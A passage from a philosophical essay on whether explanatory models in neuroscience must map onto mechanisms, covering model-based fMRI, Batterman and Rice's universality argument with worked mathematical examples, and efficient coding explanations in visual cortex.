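For JIM, he describes an experiment by Kenneth Hayworth and Biederman, which assumes that a brain region responds less when it represents the same thing twice in a row. Participants saw pairs of line drawings. In some pairs, the two drawings showed the same parts of an object but shared no lines, because each contained the fragments missing from the other. In others, each drawing showed the parts of the object that the other lacked. A region at the side and underside of the brain that is involved in recognising objects responded less to the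 second drawing when the parts were the same, but not when they differed. Hayworth and Biederman inferred that the region represents parts, as one would expect from JIM, and not particular lines or whole objects.

ALCOVE and SUSTAIN required a more elaborate method called model-based fMRI. The researcher runs the model through the same trials as the participant and records the value of some internal variable on each trial. She then predicts the blood-oxygen signal that would result if neural activity followed these values, allowing for the usual delay, and searches the scans for regions whose signal rises and falls with the prediction.

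Tyler Davis, Love and Alison Preston used this method in 2012 while people learned which of two holes each cartoon beetle lived in. Six of the eight beetles followed a simple rule, for instance that thick-legged beetles live in hole A, and two were exceptions. Both models imply that people will make larger errors on the exceptions. SUSTAIN also implies that people will recognise the exceptions more strongly, because it gives them their own clusters. ALCOVE stores every beetle separately and implies no such advantage. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory, followed the error values from both models but the recognition values only from SUSTAIN. Povich concludes that SUSTAIN is better supported as an account of how people actually categorise.

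This is evidence for SUSTAIN over ALCOVE, but behavioural tests might also distinguish the two models. They make different predictions about whether people recognise exceptions better, and one can test that by showing people beetles and asking which they have seen before. The evidence for a mapping is also fairly weak. Povich counts a significant correlation between predicted and observed signals as a correspondence between model and brain. Such a correlation suggests that activity somewhere in a large region varies with one number in the model. It does not reveal individual clusters or show that they inhibit one another, as SUSTAIN requires, so it is little evidence that the model satisfies the mapping requirement's clause about causal relations among parts. Povich acknowledges that fMRI is imprecise in both space and time.

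Povich is more convincing about the modellers' intentions. Davis, Love and Preston say they are testing a proposed mapping between SUSTAIN and the medial temporal lobe, and Biederman has looked for JIM's geons in the brain. These researchers evidently think the brain is relevant to their models. Weiskopf can accept this, because he allows evidence of any kind to confirm a cognitive model and denies only that the model needs a neural counterpart in order to explain. Povich replies that a mapped model lets one ask more counterfactual questions, such as how damage to the hippocampus would affect category learning. That is a good reason to want the mapping, but someone who asks why the forager changed her mind about the mushroom when she began to attend to its size would not need to know where in her brain the comparison took place.

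## Mathematical arguments that the details do not matter

The equation for wagging fingers also fitted pairs of people swinging their legs, but fitting two kinds of system doesn't show whether or why a third kind would behave the same way. Researchers can sometimes show this mathematically by modelling many different systems and proving that, under stated conditions, they all produce the same large-scale behaviour, so most of the differences between them don't affect it. In 2014 Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that some very unrealistic models get their explanatory power from such proofs. If they are right, a model can explain without mapping onto a mechanism.

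### Sums of random numbers

The simplest example is adding random numbers. Suppose one machine tosses a fair coin and prints +1 for heads and −1 for tails, while another prints a number between −1 and +1, with every value equally likely. A histogram of the first machine's output has two spikes, and a histogram of the second's is a flat block. If each machine instead prints the sum of 100 such numbers, the two histograms become almost the same bell curve, apart from their widths.

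Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a histogram's shape departs from the bell curve. It is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance (the average squared distance), minus 3, so that its value is zero for the bell curve. Every toss of the coin lies at distance 1 from the mean, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. For the second machine, the average fourth power is 1/5 and the variance is 1/3, which gives 1.8 − 3 = −1.2.

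When the fourth power of a sum of n independent numbers is expanded, n of the terms are fourth powers of a single number. Another 3n(n − 1) are products of the squares of two different numbers, and the rest average to zero. Only the fourth powers depend on anything about the original histogram besides its variance, and the products of squares soon outnumber them as n grows. The excess kurtosis of the sum is therefore 1/n times that of a single number. For sums of 100 numbers, it is −0.02 for the coin and −0.012 for the other machine.

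The central limit theorem extends this result from kurtosis to the whole shape of the histogram, provided that the numbers are independent, or nearly so, and have finite variance. Some random processes produce enormous values so often that their variance is infinite, and their sums never approach a bell curve. But if both machines meet the conditions, examining the coin adds nothing to the explanation of why they produce the same curve.

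### Critical points and renormalization

We can also reach the bell curve in stages. We add the numbers in pairs and divide each sum by √2, which keeps the variance constant, then do the same to the results. Each round halves the excess kurtosis, which goes from −2 to −1 to −0.5 for the coin and from −1.2 to −0.6 to −0.3 for the other machine. The bell curve is a fixed point, meaning the operation leaves it unchanged.

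Physicists use a similar operation, called renormalization, to study matter near a critical point. If you heat water in a strong closed vessel, the liquid and the vapour above it become more and more alike in density, until at 647 kelvin the difference between them disappears. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, describes how it disappears with the formula

Ψ ∝ ε^β

where Ψ is the difference in density, ε is the fraction by which the temperature falls short of the critical temperature, and β is a number called a critical exponent. If β is 1/3, coming eight times closer to the critical temperature halves the difference in density. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at about 304 kelvin and has quite different molecules, but its exponent is the same. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, scaling each by its own critical temperature and density,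 and all eight fell on one curve. The magnetisation of a heated iron magnet fades away with much the same exponent.

A magnet modeled as a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down, illustrates how renormalization accounts for this. A method due to Leo Kadanoff groups the arrows into blocks of four and replaces each block with a single arrow that points the way most of them did, choosing at random if there is a tie. It then shrinks the grid until the arrows are as close together as before, and repeats the procedure. Each step removes fine detail, but near the critical point the magnet contains patches of aligned arrows of every size, so its large-scale pattern survives. Two magnets whose atoms interact differently begin as different models, but the procedure may carry both to the same fixed point. Systems that end up at the same fixed point form a universality class and so behave alike at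 large scale.

According to Kadanoff, the number of a system's dimensions and the symmetry of its ordered state (for example, whether the arrows can point only up or down, or in any direction) determine its class. A magnetic film thin enough to count as two-dimensional has an exponent of 1/8, whereas a solid block has one of about 1/3. Batterman treats stability as the defining property of universality. If one gradually altered the forces between the atoms until nickel turned into iron, the critical temperature would change but the exponent would stay the same.

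### Batterman and Rice's argument

Batterman and Rice begin by distinguishing the question of why one system behaves as it does from the question of why many different systems behave alike. Batterman illustrates the distinction with rainbows. The sizes and shapes of the raindrops in one shower may help explain the spacing of the bows in its rainbow, but not why rainbows keep the same spacing when the drops vary so much. Adding a similar explanation for every other rainbow would not explain this either.

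Their next premise is that scientists often answer the more general question with a minimal model. The physicist Nigel Goldenfeld described this as the model that "most economically caricatures the essential physics". It shares a few features with the real systems and misrepresents or omits nearly everything else.

Most philosophers would say that such a model explains because of the features it shares with real systems. Batterman and Rice call this the "common features" view. It includes the mapping requirement, Woodward's causal account, and accounts on which an equation mirrors some non-causal structure in the world. They object that citing the common features does not explain why the behaviour requires them, why the remaining details make no difference, or why such different systems share these features.

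The last premise is that one can answer all three by working out the universality class. The transformation removes the details that do not matter, and the features that remain are necessary for the behaviour. Batterman and Rice conclude that a minimal model explains because there is a "story about why large classes of features are irrelevant" and a demonstration that the model belongs to the same class as the real systems. The model may be accurate about the common features, but on their view this accuracy is not what makes it explanatory, so they are rejecting much more than the mapping requirement.

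### A fluid on a grid

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid. Particles sit on a grid in which every point has six neighbours, and at each time step every particle moves to the next point in its direction of travel. The only other rule is that when particles meet and their momenta cancel out, as when two collide head-on, they all turn through 60°. Real molecules don't move in steps along a grid, and they can travel in any direction.

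With thousands of particles and some averaging over neighbouring points, the model nevertheless flows like a real fluid. In a pipe, for example, a slow, steady stream is fastest along the middle and motionless at the walls, and its speed follows a parabola. Halfway between the middle and the wall, the speed is 1 − (1/2)² = 75% of its maximum. The lattice gas reproduces this profile, which engineers normally calculate from the Navier–Stokes equations. Those equations treat a fluid as continuous and have no terms for individual molecules.

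According to Batterman and Rice, the model and real fluids share three features. The first is locality, which means that particles affect only those close to them. The second is conservation, which means that collisions neither create nor destroy particles or momentum. If collisions destroyed momentum, a current would die out even far from any wall. The third is symmetry, which means that the fluid behaves the same way in every direction. The model uses a six-sided grid to provide this symmetry. An earlier lattice gas on a square grid, by Jean Hardy, Olivier de Pazzis and Yves Pomeau, had the other two features, but its fluid flowed differently depending on its direction relative to the grid.

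So symmetry makes a difference, but the shape of molecules normally does not. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, points out an exception. Many liquid crystals have rod-shaped molecules that tend to line up, which gives the liquid a preferred direction. The ordinary Navier–Stokes equations then fail, and physicists have to add terms for the alignment.

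### Sons and daughters

The other example is R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why males and females are about equally common in many species, although the species differ greatly in how they mate and raise their young. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females do. If males are rarer, the average male has more children than the average female. Parents with a genetic tendency to produce sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer the rarer sex. The same reasoning applies if females are rarer.

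This assumes that a son and a daughter need the same amount of food and effort from their parents. Suppose instead that a son takes 2 units to raise and a daughter takes 1, and that each pair of parents has 12 units. They can raise six sons, twelve daughters or some mixture. Imagine a population of 300 males and 300 females that produces 600 young. Each male and each female has two on average, so six sons would give their parents 12 grandchildren and twelve daughters would give them 24. Raising daughters produces more grandchildren from the same resources, so daughters become more common.

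By the time there are 200 males and 400 females, again with 600 young, the average male has 3 offspring and the average female 1.5. Six sons and twelve daughters now yield 18 grandchildren each, so neither choice has an advantage. If males became rarer still, at 100 to 500, six sons would yield 36 grandchildren and twelve daughters only 14.4, which would push the ratio back. The population therefore settles at one male to two females, and parents as a whole spend equal amounts on each sex. In general, the proportion of males is

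C_F / (C_M + C_F)

where C_M is the cost of a son and C_F the cost of a daughter. (Povich, who attributes his formula to Batterman and Rice, has C_M on top. In this example that would give 2/3, which is the proportion of daughters.)

Batterman and Rice treat populations with a one-to-one ratio as a universality class. These populations share what Batterman and Rice call linear substitution cost, which here means that a parent can always exchange one son for one daughter. Details such as mating habits, body size and the genetics of sex determination do not matter.

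The comparison with physics is looser for Fisher's sex-ratio argument. Fisher showed that if sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, a population will approach equal numbers of males and females, whichever sex starts out more common and whatever the population's other characteristics. This resembles movement towards a fixed point. But nobody has applied renormalization to populations, and Povich notes that Batterman and Rice do not say which mathematical method would replace it.

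### Neurons at the onset of firing

Ross applies Batterman's approach to neuroscience. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin passed steady currents of different strengths into single nerve cells from crabs. The cells he called class I fired very slowly when the current was just strong enough to make them fire, and sped up smoothly as it increased. Class II cells started firing at a fairly high rate, and class III cells could not keep firing. Researchers have since found class I behaviour in the motor neurons of crustaceans, in the rat hippocampus and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly at the molecular level. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically uses over a dozen kinds of channel in its own proportions.

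Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell provided the central part of the explanation in 1986. A detailed model of a neuron contains equations for the voltage across the membrane and for the opening and closing of channels. Modellers can often simplify it by replacing each fast-changing quantity with the value it quickly reaches. This leaves two variables, one that excites the cell and one that restores it, so each possible state of the cell is a point on a plane. In class I models, the resting state and the threshold for firing both lie on a closed loop in this plane. A stronger current brings them closer together until they merge and vanish. With no resting state to stop at, the cell's state keeps moving around the loop, and the cell fires once per circuit. Mathematicians call this change a saddle-node bifurcation on an invariant circle.

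Ermentrout and Kopell proved that, near this bifurcation, a change of variables turns every such model into the same equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the cell's position on a circle, θ′ is the rate at which it moves, and r is the input, measured from the level at which firing begins. The cell fires as it passes 180°. If r is −0.25, θ′ is zero where cos θ = 0.6, at about −53° and +53°. The cell rests at −53°. It returns there after a small push, but a push that carries it beyond +53° sends it around the circle once. At r = 0 the two points meet at 0°. When r is positive, θ′ is never zero and the cell fires repeatedly, although it slows down near 0°, where its speed is only 2r. This delay allows class I cells to fire so slowly.

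We can work out the firing rate by setting x = tan(θ/2), which turns the equation into

x′ = x² + r

One circuit takes x from minus infinity to plus infinity and lasts for the integral of 1/(x² + r) over that range, which is π/√r. The firing rate is therefore √r/π. With r = 0.01 the cell fires every 31.4 units of time, and with r = 0.04 every 15.7, so four times the input gives twice the rate. A real neuron's channels determine how much current it needs to start firing and how many spikes per second a given current above that threshold produces. They do not change the square-root relationship between rate and excess current, as long as the input stays close to the threshold.

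Ross argues that this canonical model fails both clauses of the mapping requirement. The input r comes from outside the cell, and θ summarises the state of the whole cell without standing for any part of it. A model that included one neuron's channels would no longer represent the others in the class. Kaplan and Craver had written that finding a similar pattern in other systems is "merely suggestive", since it only adds to what needs explaining. Ross answers that the similarity is what neuroscientists wanted to explain. She accepts that mechanisms explain why a particular neuron belongs to class I, and that the equation alone might be only a description. On her account, the explanation is the equation together with the steps that lead to it from each detailed model.

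This convincingly explains why neurons with different channels speed up in the same way. It explains less well why so many neurons are class I, because the theorem assumes the bifurcation, and the channels determine whether a neuron has it. In models, adding a potassium current that switches on just below the threshold can turn a class I neuron into class II. A mechanist could reply that class I neurons therefore share a feature of their organisation, a certain balance of currents near the threshold, which different sets of channels can produce. That seems right, but the canonical equation does not represent this balance.

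Mazviita Chirimuuta draws a looser comparison between universality classes and computations that recur in many parts of the brain.

### Lange's objections

Lange (2015) raised three objections to Batterman and Rice in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*. McKenna defends Batterman and Rice against all three in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*.

Lange's first objection is that if the lattice gas explains the flow of water because both belong to the same universality class, water should equally explain the lattice gas, and no scientist reasons like that. McKenna thinks the objection mistakes what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is the pattern that water, oil and the lattice gas all show. On this reading, the lattice gas is another instance of the pattern, not an explanation of water, and the explanation comes from the mathematics that puts them all in one class.

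I see nothing in this reply that Lange could easily dismiss, but it changes the original claim. Batterman and Rice wanted to show how a caricature can be explanatory, whereas on McKenna's reading a caricature has no explanatory power by itself. Ross says much the same about her canonical equation. The mapping requirement is a condition on models, so a mechanist could accept all this and still hold that a *model* explains only by mapping onto a mechanism. But the mechanist couldn't then say that every explanation in neuroscience comes from a model that maps onto one.

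Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice's view collapses into the common features account they reject, because all members of the class share the feature of reaching the same fixed point. McKenna replies that a common features account, as Batterman and Rice define it, gives the same answer to both how accurate a model must be to explain and what makes it explanatory. Membership of the class might help answer the second question, but it doesn't specify which features of a fluid the model must represent accurately. This reply saves the definition, though Lange's point has some force because the explanation now depends on a fact about the real systems. Even if Lange is right, this gives mechanists little support, because reaching a fixed point under a mathematical operation is neither a part of a fluid nor an activity of one.

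Finally, Lange denies that an explanation has to account for the facts it relies on. We can use a fluid's symmetry to explain its behaviour without explaining why the fluid is symmetrical. McKenna replies that, until we have answered Batterman and Rice's three questions, the resemblance between the lattice gas and water might be a coincidence, and we would not know how far to trust the model. But this is a reason to want evidence that the model is reliable, and Lange can agree that we need such evidence while denying that it is part of the explanation.

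### Explaining by what the behaviour depends on

Povich reached a similar objection independently and also offered an alternative. He argues that renormalization shows that the details are irrelevant, but not why. He compares this to the cerebellum, which seems to be irrelevant to consciousness although it contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex. Knowing that it is irrelevant does not tell us why. Renormalization also does not explain why water is symmetrical and liquid crystals are not. To explain that, one has to look at their molecules.

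He also doubts that we need to know. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. A model of a plain sphere would explain this shared behaviour even if we had no idea why colour makes no difference to rolling, or why fruit and sports equipment should both be round. If an explanation had to account for every fact it cites, it would also have to account for the facts cited in that further account, and so on forever, so Batterman and Rice would need a reason to stop where they do.

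In place of their view, Povich proposes the generalized ontic conception. It is "ontic" because it looks to the world, not to the form of a theory, to tell an explanation from a mere description. On this view, a model explains by accurately representing the things on which the explanandum depends, which lets us answer counterfactual questions about it. The dependence need not be causal. For example, the flow of a liquid crystal depends on the shape of its molecules, but Povich does not regard this as causation, because the molecules are parts of the liquid and parts do not cause what the whole does. He doesn't think they form a mechanism either, because they lack the necessary organisation. On his account, renormalization remains indispensable for discovering which features matter.

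The sphere is a good example, and I think Povich is right that explanations may leave their starting points unexplained. His distinction between showing that and showing why works less well for mathematical cases. When we expanded the fourth power of a sum, we saw why the original shape stops mattering. It enters through n terms, and 3n(n − 1) others outweigh them. Someone who knew only that independence and finite variance were the relevant features would not know this. Povich admits in a footnote that the distinction is blurry for the lattice gas.

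Povich disagrees little with Batterman and Rice about the mapping requirement. Although he defends mechanistic explanation in psychology elsewhere, he says they are probably right that mechanistic accounts cannot capture these models. He argues that a model should accurately represent whatever the behaviour depends on, which may be a symmetry or a cost.

### Whether these explanations are causal

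Batterman and Rice think it "stretches the imagination" to call locality, conservation or symmetry causes. Povich agrees about conservation and locality, since it is hard to see how anyone could intervene on a law of nature. But an intervention could change the sex ratio. If we injected all the males of a population, over many generations, with something that raised their metabolism, they would take more resources to rear, and the ratio would drift away from one to one. By Woodward's test, the resources needed to rear offspring are therefore a cause of the ratio, although Fisher's model doesn't include a mechanism.

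Many philosophers have taken renormalization to be a clear case of non-causal explanation. Alexander Reutlinger argued in 2014 that its mathematical operations do the explanatory work. He counts an explanation as non-causal if it contains a non-causal element that ensures its success. Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, objects that this criterion is too broad. The explanation of why one billiard ball moved another would also fail without its mathematics, yet it is plainly causal. She therefore adds the requirement that the mathematics have no "causal tether", meaning that it does not represent causal information. She grants that purely arithmetical cases, such as the nine coins and two purses, meet this requirement, but she thinks nobody has given a good reason to believe that renormalization does. She offers no causal account of her own and aims only to return the burden of proof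 to those who call renormalization non-causal.

In 2019, Alexander Franklin addressed the related question of whether the explanation of universality reduces to lower-level physics. That explanation relies on the fact that a system at its critical point looks the same at every scale, which he argues can be explained in terms of the system's smaller parts. He would still keep the large-scale explanation. His argument doesn't establish that the explanation is causal, but it weakens the impression that renormalization has nothing to do with how the atoms behave.

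Whether the explanation is causal probably depends on what is being explained. Heating a magnet makes it lose its magnetisation, and growing a magnet as an extremely thin film rather than a thick block changes its exponent. Both are ordinary cases of cause and effect. Nickel and iron having the same exponent is not an event, and it is much harder to name a cause for it. The explanation doesn't list parts and what they do in either case, so the objection to the mapping requirement stands whether or not Sullivan is right.

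### Placing a real system in a class

*Explanatory Schemas and the Process of Model Building* examines historical cases of statistical modelling and finds three steps in them: an idealization, a mathematical operation, and an interpretation of the result as an explanation. A proof secures only the second step. It establishes that any system meeting certain conditions will behave in a certain way, but researchers still have to find out whether a given system meets those conditions.

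If we glued our 100 coins together so that they always landed the same way up, their sum would be either +100 or −100, with an excess kurtosis of −2, just as for one coin. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply. Fisher's argument has a similar condition, because it assumes that males compete for mates throughout the population, and we have to observe a species to find out whether they do. W. D. Hamilton pointed out in 1967 that in some parasitic wasps brothers compete mainly with each other, for their own sisters. Extra sons are then largely wasted, and the mothers produce many more daughters than sons.

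For neurons, the theorem requires a particular type of bifurcation. A researcher can test for it by injecting weak currents and checking whether the firing rate starts near zero and grows as the square root of the current above the threshold. But random fluctuations make a neuron fire occasionally below its threshold, which blurs the curve near the threshold, where the theorem applies. Further from the threshold, the rate may follow a different curve that depends on the neuron's ion channels.

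Systems can have similar exponents without belonging to the same class. Batterman's table gives exponents of 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.359 for helium as it becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction. He treats these values as equal within experimental error and puts all three substances in one class. Physicists now generally assign superfluid helium to a different class because its ordered state has a different symmetry, and the two classes happen to have similar exponents. Similar curves in the scaling laws of AI models also need not have a common origin.

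Rice has since extended the argument to active matter, which consists of large groups of things that each use energy to move, such as flocks of birds and colonies of bacteria. In a minimal model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, each particle moves at a constant speed and repeatedly adopts the average direction of its neighbours, with some random error. When the error is small enough, the whole group heads the same way. Rice holds that universality justifies applying such models to systems with very different mechanisms, and that accounts based on shared causes or mechanisms cannot explain why the models work. Vicsek's first simulations, in 1995, suggested that order builds up gradually as the error falls, like magnetisation in a cooling magnet. In 2004 Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté ran much larger simulations and found that order appears abruptly. An abrupt change has no critical point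 of the kind that renormalization explained in magnets, so the comparison with magnets cannot by itself show that flocks and bacteria belong to one universality class.

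## Optimal codes compared with recorded neurons

Neuroscientists seldom have a theorem like Ermentrout and Kopell's to explain why different cells or circuits behave alike, and often appeal instead to what the behaviour achieves. A nerve cell has a limited range of responses and uses energy whenever it fires, so a good code carries as much useful information as it can while using little energy. An efficient coding explanation explains a property of neurons by showing that it belongs to such a code. In 2014 Chirimuuta argued that these explanations pass the mechanists' own counterfactual test without mapping onto a mechanism. Her two main examples come from the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cerebral cortex.

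### Dividing by the neighbours

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's V1 that respond strongly to a bar of light at one place and one angle. They proposed that each of these "simple cells" adds up the signals from a row of cells in a relay station between the eye and the cortex. Summation alone doesn't explain cross-orientation suppression, in which a cell that responds strongly to a vertical bar responds much less when a horizontal bar crosses the vertical one. The horizontal bar has no effect on the cell by itself, so adding it should not change the sum.

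In 1992 David Heeger proposed that the activity of neighbouring cells divides each cell's response:

Ē = E / (σ² + ΣE)

Here E is the cell's drive, the excitation it gets from the stimulus. ΣE is the total drive of a local pool of cells, including this one, and σ² is a constant that sets how strong a stimulus must be before the response levels off. If σ² is 1, and a vertical bar gives the cell a drive of 10 and excites no other cell in the pool, the response is 10/(1 + 10), or about 0.91. A horizontal bar adds nothing to this cell's drive but adds 10 to the pool's total by exciting other cells, so the response to both bars together is 10/(1 + 20), or about 0.48.

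The cell does not respond to the horizontal bar alone, so 0.48 is close to the average of its responses to the two bars. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023) report in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* that visual cortex typically behaves like this. They recorded from awake mice and found that the strength of normalization varied from cell to cell much as it does in cats and macaques.

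Heeger also suggested that the division helps cells keep signalling a bar's angle as the contrast of the image rises. A cell's firing rate has a limit, so its response has to level off. Suppose that a tilted bar drives one cell by 10 and another, which prefers a different angle, by 5. If each cell levelled off separately, according to E/(1 + E), their responses would be 0.91 and 0.83. At ten times the drive they would be 0.99 and 0.98, and the angle would be hard to tell. With a shared pool, the responses are 10/16 and 5/16 at first, and 100/151 and 50/151 at ten times the drive. The first cell always responds twice as strongly as the second, so the angle remains clear at any contrast.

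### An equation that outlived its mechanism

In 1994 Matteo Carandini and Heeger proposed shunting inhibition as the mechanism. Neighbouring cells release the transmitter GABA, which opens channels in a cell's membrane. Current leaks out through these channels, so the same excitation changes the cell's voltage less. Carandini and Heeger could derive the normalization equation from a fairly realistic model of the membrane. If shunting inhibition causes cross-orientation suppression, a drug that blocks the effect of GABA should abolish the suppression, but when experimenters applied such a drug to V1, the suppression remained. In 2002 Carandini, Heeger and Walter Senn suggested instead that the synapses bringing signals into the cortex weaken with use, and that a second bar makes them weaken more.

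A mechanist would call this a how-possibly model that failed its test. But the equation continued to predict how cells respond. In 2012 Carandini and Heeger presented normalization as a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that the brain applies in many places, like linear filtering or exponentiation. Equations of the same form describe cells in the retina, the auditory cortex and the fly olfactory system, as well as the effects of attention. Several mechanisms seem to carry out the division. Carandini and Heeger concluded that these systems share a computation but not necessarily a circuit, and that normalization is widespread because of what it computes.

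Researchers have not settled which mechanism V1 uses. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* cites evidence for recurrent amplification, in which cells excite one another and the circuit amplifies weak inputs more than strong ones. The paper treats normalization as a description that various mechanisms could satisfy.

Chirimuuta grants that one could read ΣE as a rough description of inhibition, which would make the model a mechanism sketch. She objects that filling in the sketch would not improve the model for this purpose. If Heeger had written GABA channels into the equation, it would have covered fewer systems and, as it turned out, been wrong about V1. She still allows that mechanisms matter for some purposes, such as developing a drug, which requires knowing about the channels. Working out from a brain scan what a person was looking at may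 require only the computation.

### A receptive field without parts

The Gabor model is harder to read as a sketch. A cell's receptive field is the region of the visual field where light affects its firing, together with the pattern of that effect. In a typical simple cell, light excites the cell along one strip and inhibits it along the strips on either side. The model describes this pattern as a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

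g(x, y) = K exp[−½(x²/a² + y²/b²)] cos[2π(U₀x + V₀y) + P]

Light at (x, y) excites the cell if g is positive there and inhibits it if g is negative. The numbers a and b set the width and length of the patch, U₀ and V₀ set the spacing and direction of the stripes, P sets their position within the patch, and K scales the pattern. A researcher can estimate all of these by showing patterns to an animal and recording from one cell, without knowing what the cell is connected to. None of them stands for a neuron, a synapse or a current, so the model fails both clauses of the mapping requirement. Kaplan had already classed a similar model of retinal cells as merely phenomenal.

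Hubel and Wiesel's row of inputs explains how a simple cell might come to have such a field. In 1985 John Daugman offered an answer to the question of why it should have one. A cell with a small receptive field can signal precisely where something is, but it is poor at distinguishing fine stripes from coarse ones, because that requires looking at several stripes. A cell with a large field has the opposite problem. In one dimension, the trade-off is

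Δx · Δf ≥ 1/(4π) ≈ 0.08

where Δx is the uncertainty about position and Δf is the uncertainty about spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. If Δx is 0.1 degrees, Δf is at least 0.8 stripes per degree. Halving one doubles the minimum of the other. The physicist Dennis Gabor had shown in 1946 that a wave with a bell-shaped envelope reaches this limit. (For receptive fields, the result strictly applies to a pair of cells whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart.) A patch that ended abruptly would do far worse.

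Chirimuuta argues that this lets us answer counterfactual questions. For instance, if V1 did not need information about spatial frequency, we should expect its receptive fields to be small spots without stripes, which minimise uncertainty about position alone. This answer does not depend on how the cells are wired. However, a Gabor function of any width reaches the same limit, so the limit may explain the shape of the fields but not their sizes.

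### Deriving a code and comparing it with recordings

*Mechanism, Explanatory Pluralism and Efficient Coding Explanation in Neuroscience* (Barberis, 2017) compares explanations like Daugman's with optimality models elsewhere in biology. A researcher states what the neurons have to do and what limits them, such as noise, energy or the number of cells, then calculates which possible code would do the task best within those limits. Recordings show how close real neurons come to that code.

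Simon Laughlin followed this procedure in 1981 for cells in a fly's eye that signal contrast, or how much brighter or darker a point is than its background. Imagine for simplicity that such a cell has only four distinguishable levels of response. If noise never confuses them, the information it carries, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the proportion of the time that the cell spends at each level. H is greatest, at 2 bits, when the cell uses all four levels equally often. But natural scenes contain many small contrasts and few large ones. If the cell divided the range of contrasts into four equal parts, it might use each middle level 45% of the time and each outer level 5%, and would carry only 1.47 bits. It would do better to draw the boundaries closer together where contrasts are common, so that each level covers a quarter of the contrasts it meets. With many levels, the ideal response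 to a contrast, as a fraction of the maximum, is the proportion of contrasts in the environment that lie below it.

Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, calculated the ideal curve and found that the recorded responses lay close to it. He fitted only the overall scale to the cells. In 2012, Eizaburo Doi and colleagues made a similar comparison for the primate retina. They calculated the maximum information about natural images that its output cells could transmit, given the number of cells, the total variance of their responses and the total strength of their connections. From the measured connections between light receptors and output cells, they estimated that the real retina transmits about 80% of this maximum.

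The calculation can also minimise energy use instead of maximising information. Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *Pluralistic Mechanism*, discusses an example by David Attwell and Laughlin, in which a group of neurons has to represent 100 different conditions. The group needs 100 cells if one active cell stands for each condition, but only 15 if a pair of active cells does, because 15 cells form 15 × 14/2 = 105 pairs. Every cell uses some energy at rest, and an active cell uses an extra amount that grows with its firing rate. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that this extra amount equals the resting energy use at 0.62 spikes per second, and is 6.4 times as large at 4 spikes per second and 64 times as large at 40. The table gives the total energy, with the resting energy use of one cell as the unit.

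| Active cells per condition | Cells needed | Energy at 0.62 spikes/s | Energy at 4 spikes/s | Energy at 40 spikes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 106.4 | 164 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 27.8 | 143 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 29.2 | 202 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 34.6 | 265 |

Three or four active cells are best at the lowest rate, and two at the others. One cell per condition would be best if each active cell used more than 85 extra units, because that code uses 100 units plus the extra for one active cell, while the code with pairs uses 15 units plus the extra for two. We can't infer anything about the brain from this until someone records how many cells are active at once.

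### Another sense of "minimal"

Chirimuuta classes the models in these explanations as minimal, but she distinguishes them from two other types of minimal model. Michael Weisberg's minimal models include only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. On some readings, the Hodgkin–Huxley model is one of these, because it describes the changes in membrane conductance that produce a nerve impulse and leaves out the channels responsible for them. Batterman's minimal models depend on a mathematical procedure such as renormalization. Chirimuuta calls her own type "I-minimal" (for "interpretative" and "informational"). These models leave out the biophysics to describe how a neuron or group of neurons processes information, and they are then used to explain why the neurons process it that way.

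Chirimuuta's models, like Batterman's, can apply to systems with very different parts. But nobody has proved that a fly's antenna and a cat's cortex must both normalize. She claims that they do so because they have similar needs. Unlike Batterman's argument, this claim assumes that evolution, development or learning tends to push neurons towards efficient codes. She accepts this and thinks the explanation need not specify the process. That seems reasonable, since one can know that a river has smoothed a stone without knowing the history of each scratch. But if no such process existed, the match between Laughlin's curve and his recordings would be a coincidence.

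### Causes and mathematical limits

In 2014 Chirimuuta counted efficient coding explanations as causal in Woodward's sense. Her evidence was work by Martin Wainwright, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli linking the strength of normalization to the statistics of the images an animal has recently seen. An experimenter can change those images, and the code should change in response. She compared such explanations with the biologist Ernst Mayr's "ultimate" explanations, which cite the evolutionary history of a trait rather than the mechanism that now produces it.

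This gives mechanists an easy reply. If an efficient coding explanation cites the past causes of a code, it is etiological, and Siegel and Craver apply the mapping requirement only to constitutive explanations. Wajnerman Paz considers this reply and sets it aside for the sake of argument. The reply would protect the requirement, but not Kaplan's broader claim that explanatory models in computational neuroscience describe the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon. Barberis thinks Chirimuuta conceded too much by calling the explanations causal, because mechanists welcome causal information from any field as a way of narrowing down the possible mechanisms.

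Chirimuuta (2018), in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience*, argues that some efficient coding explanations are non-causal. She returns to the Gabor model and adds an example from Rahul Sarpeshkar, who compared analogue and digital computation. Analogue signals use few resources when little precision is needed, but they need steeply more as precision increases. Digital signals use more resources at low precision, but need little more as precision increases. Sarpeshkar argued that a hybrid which alternates between the two can be both precise and efficient, and that neurons probably work this way. If the trade-off did not exist, there would be no reason to expect a hybrid. But according to Chirimuuta, the trade-off follows from information theory, so no intervention could remove it.

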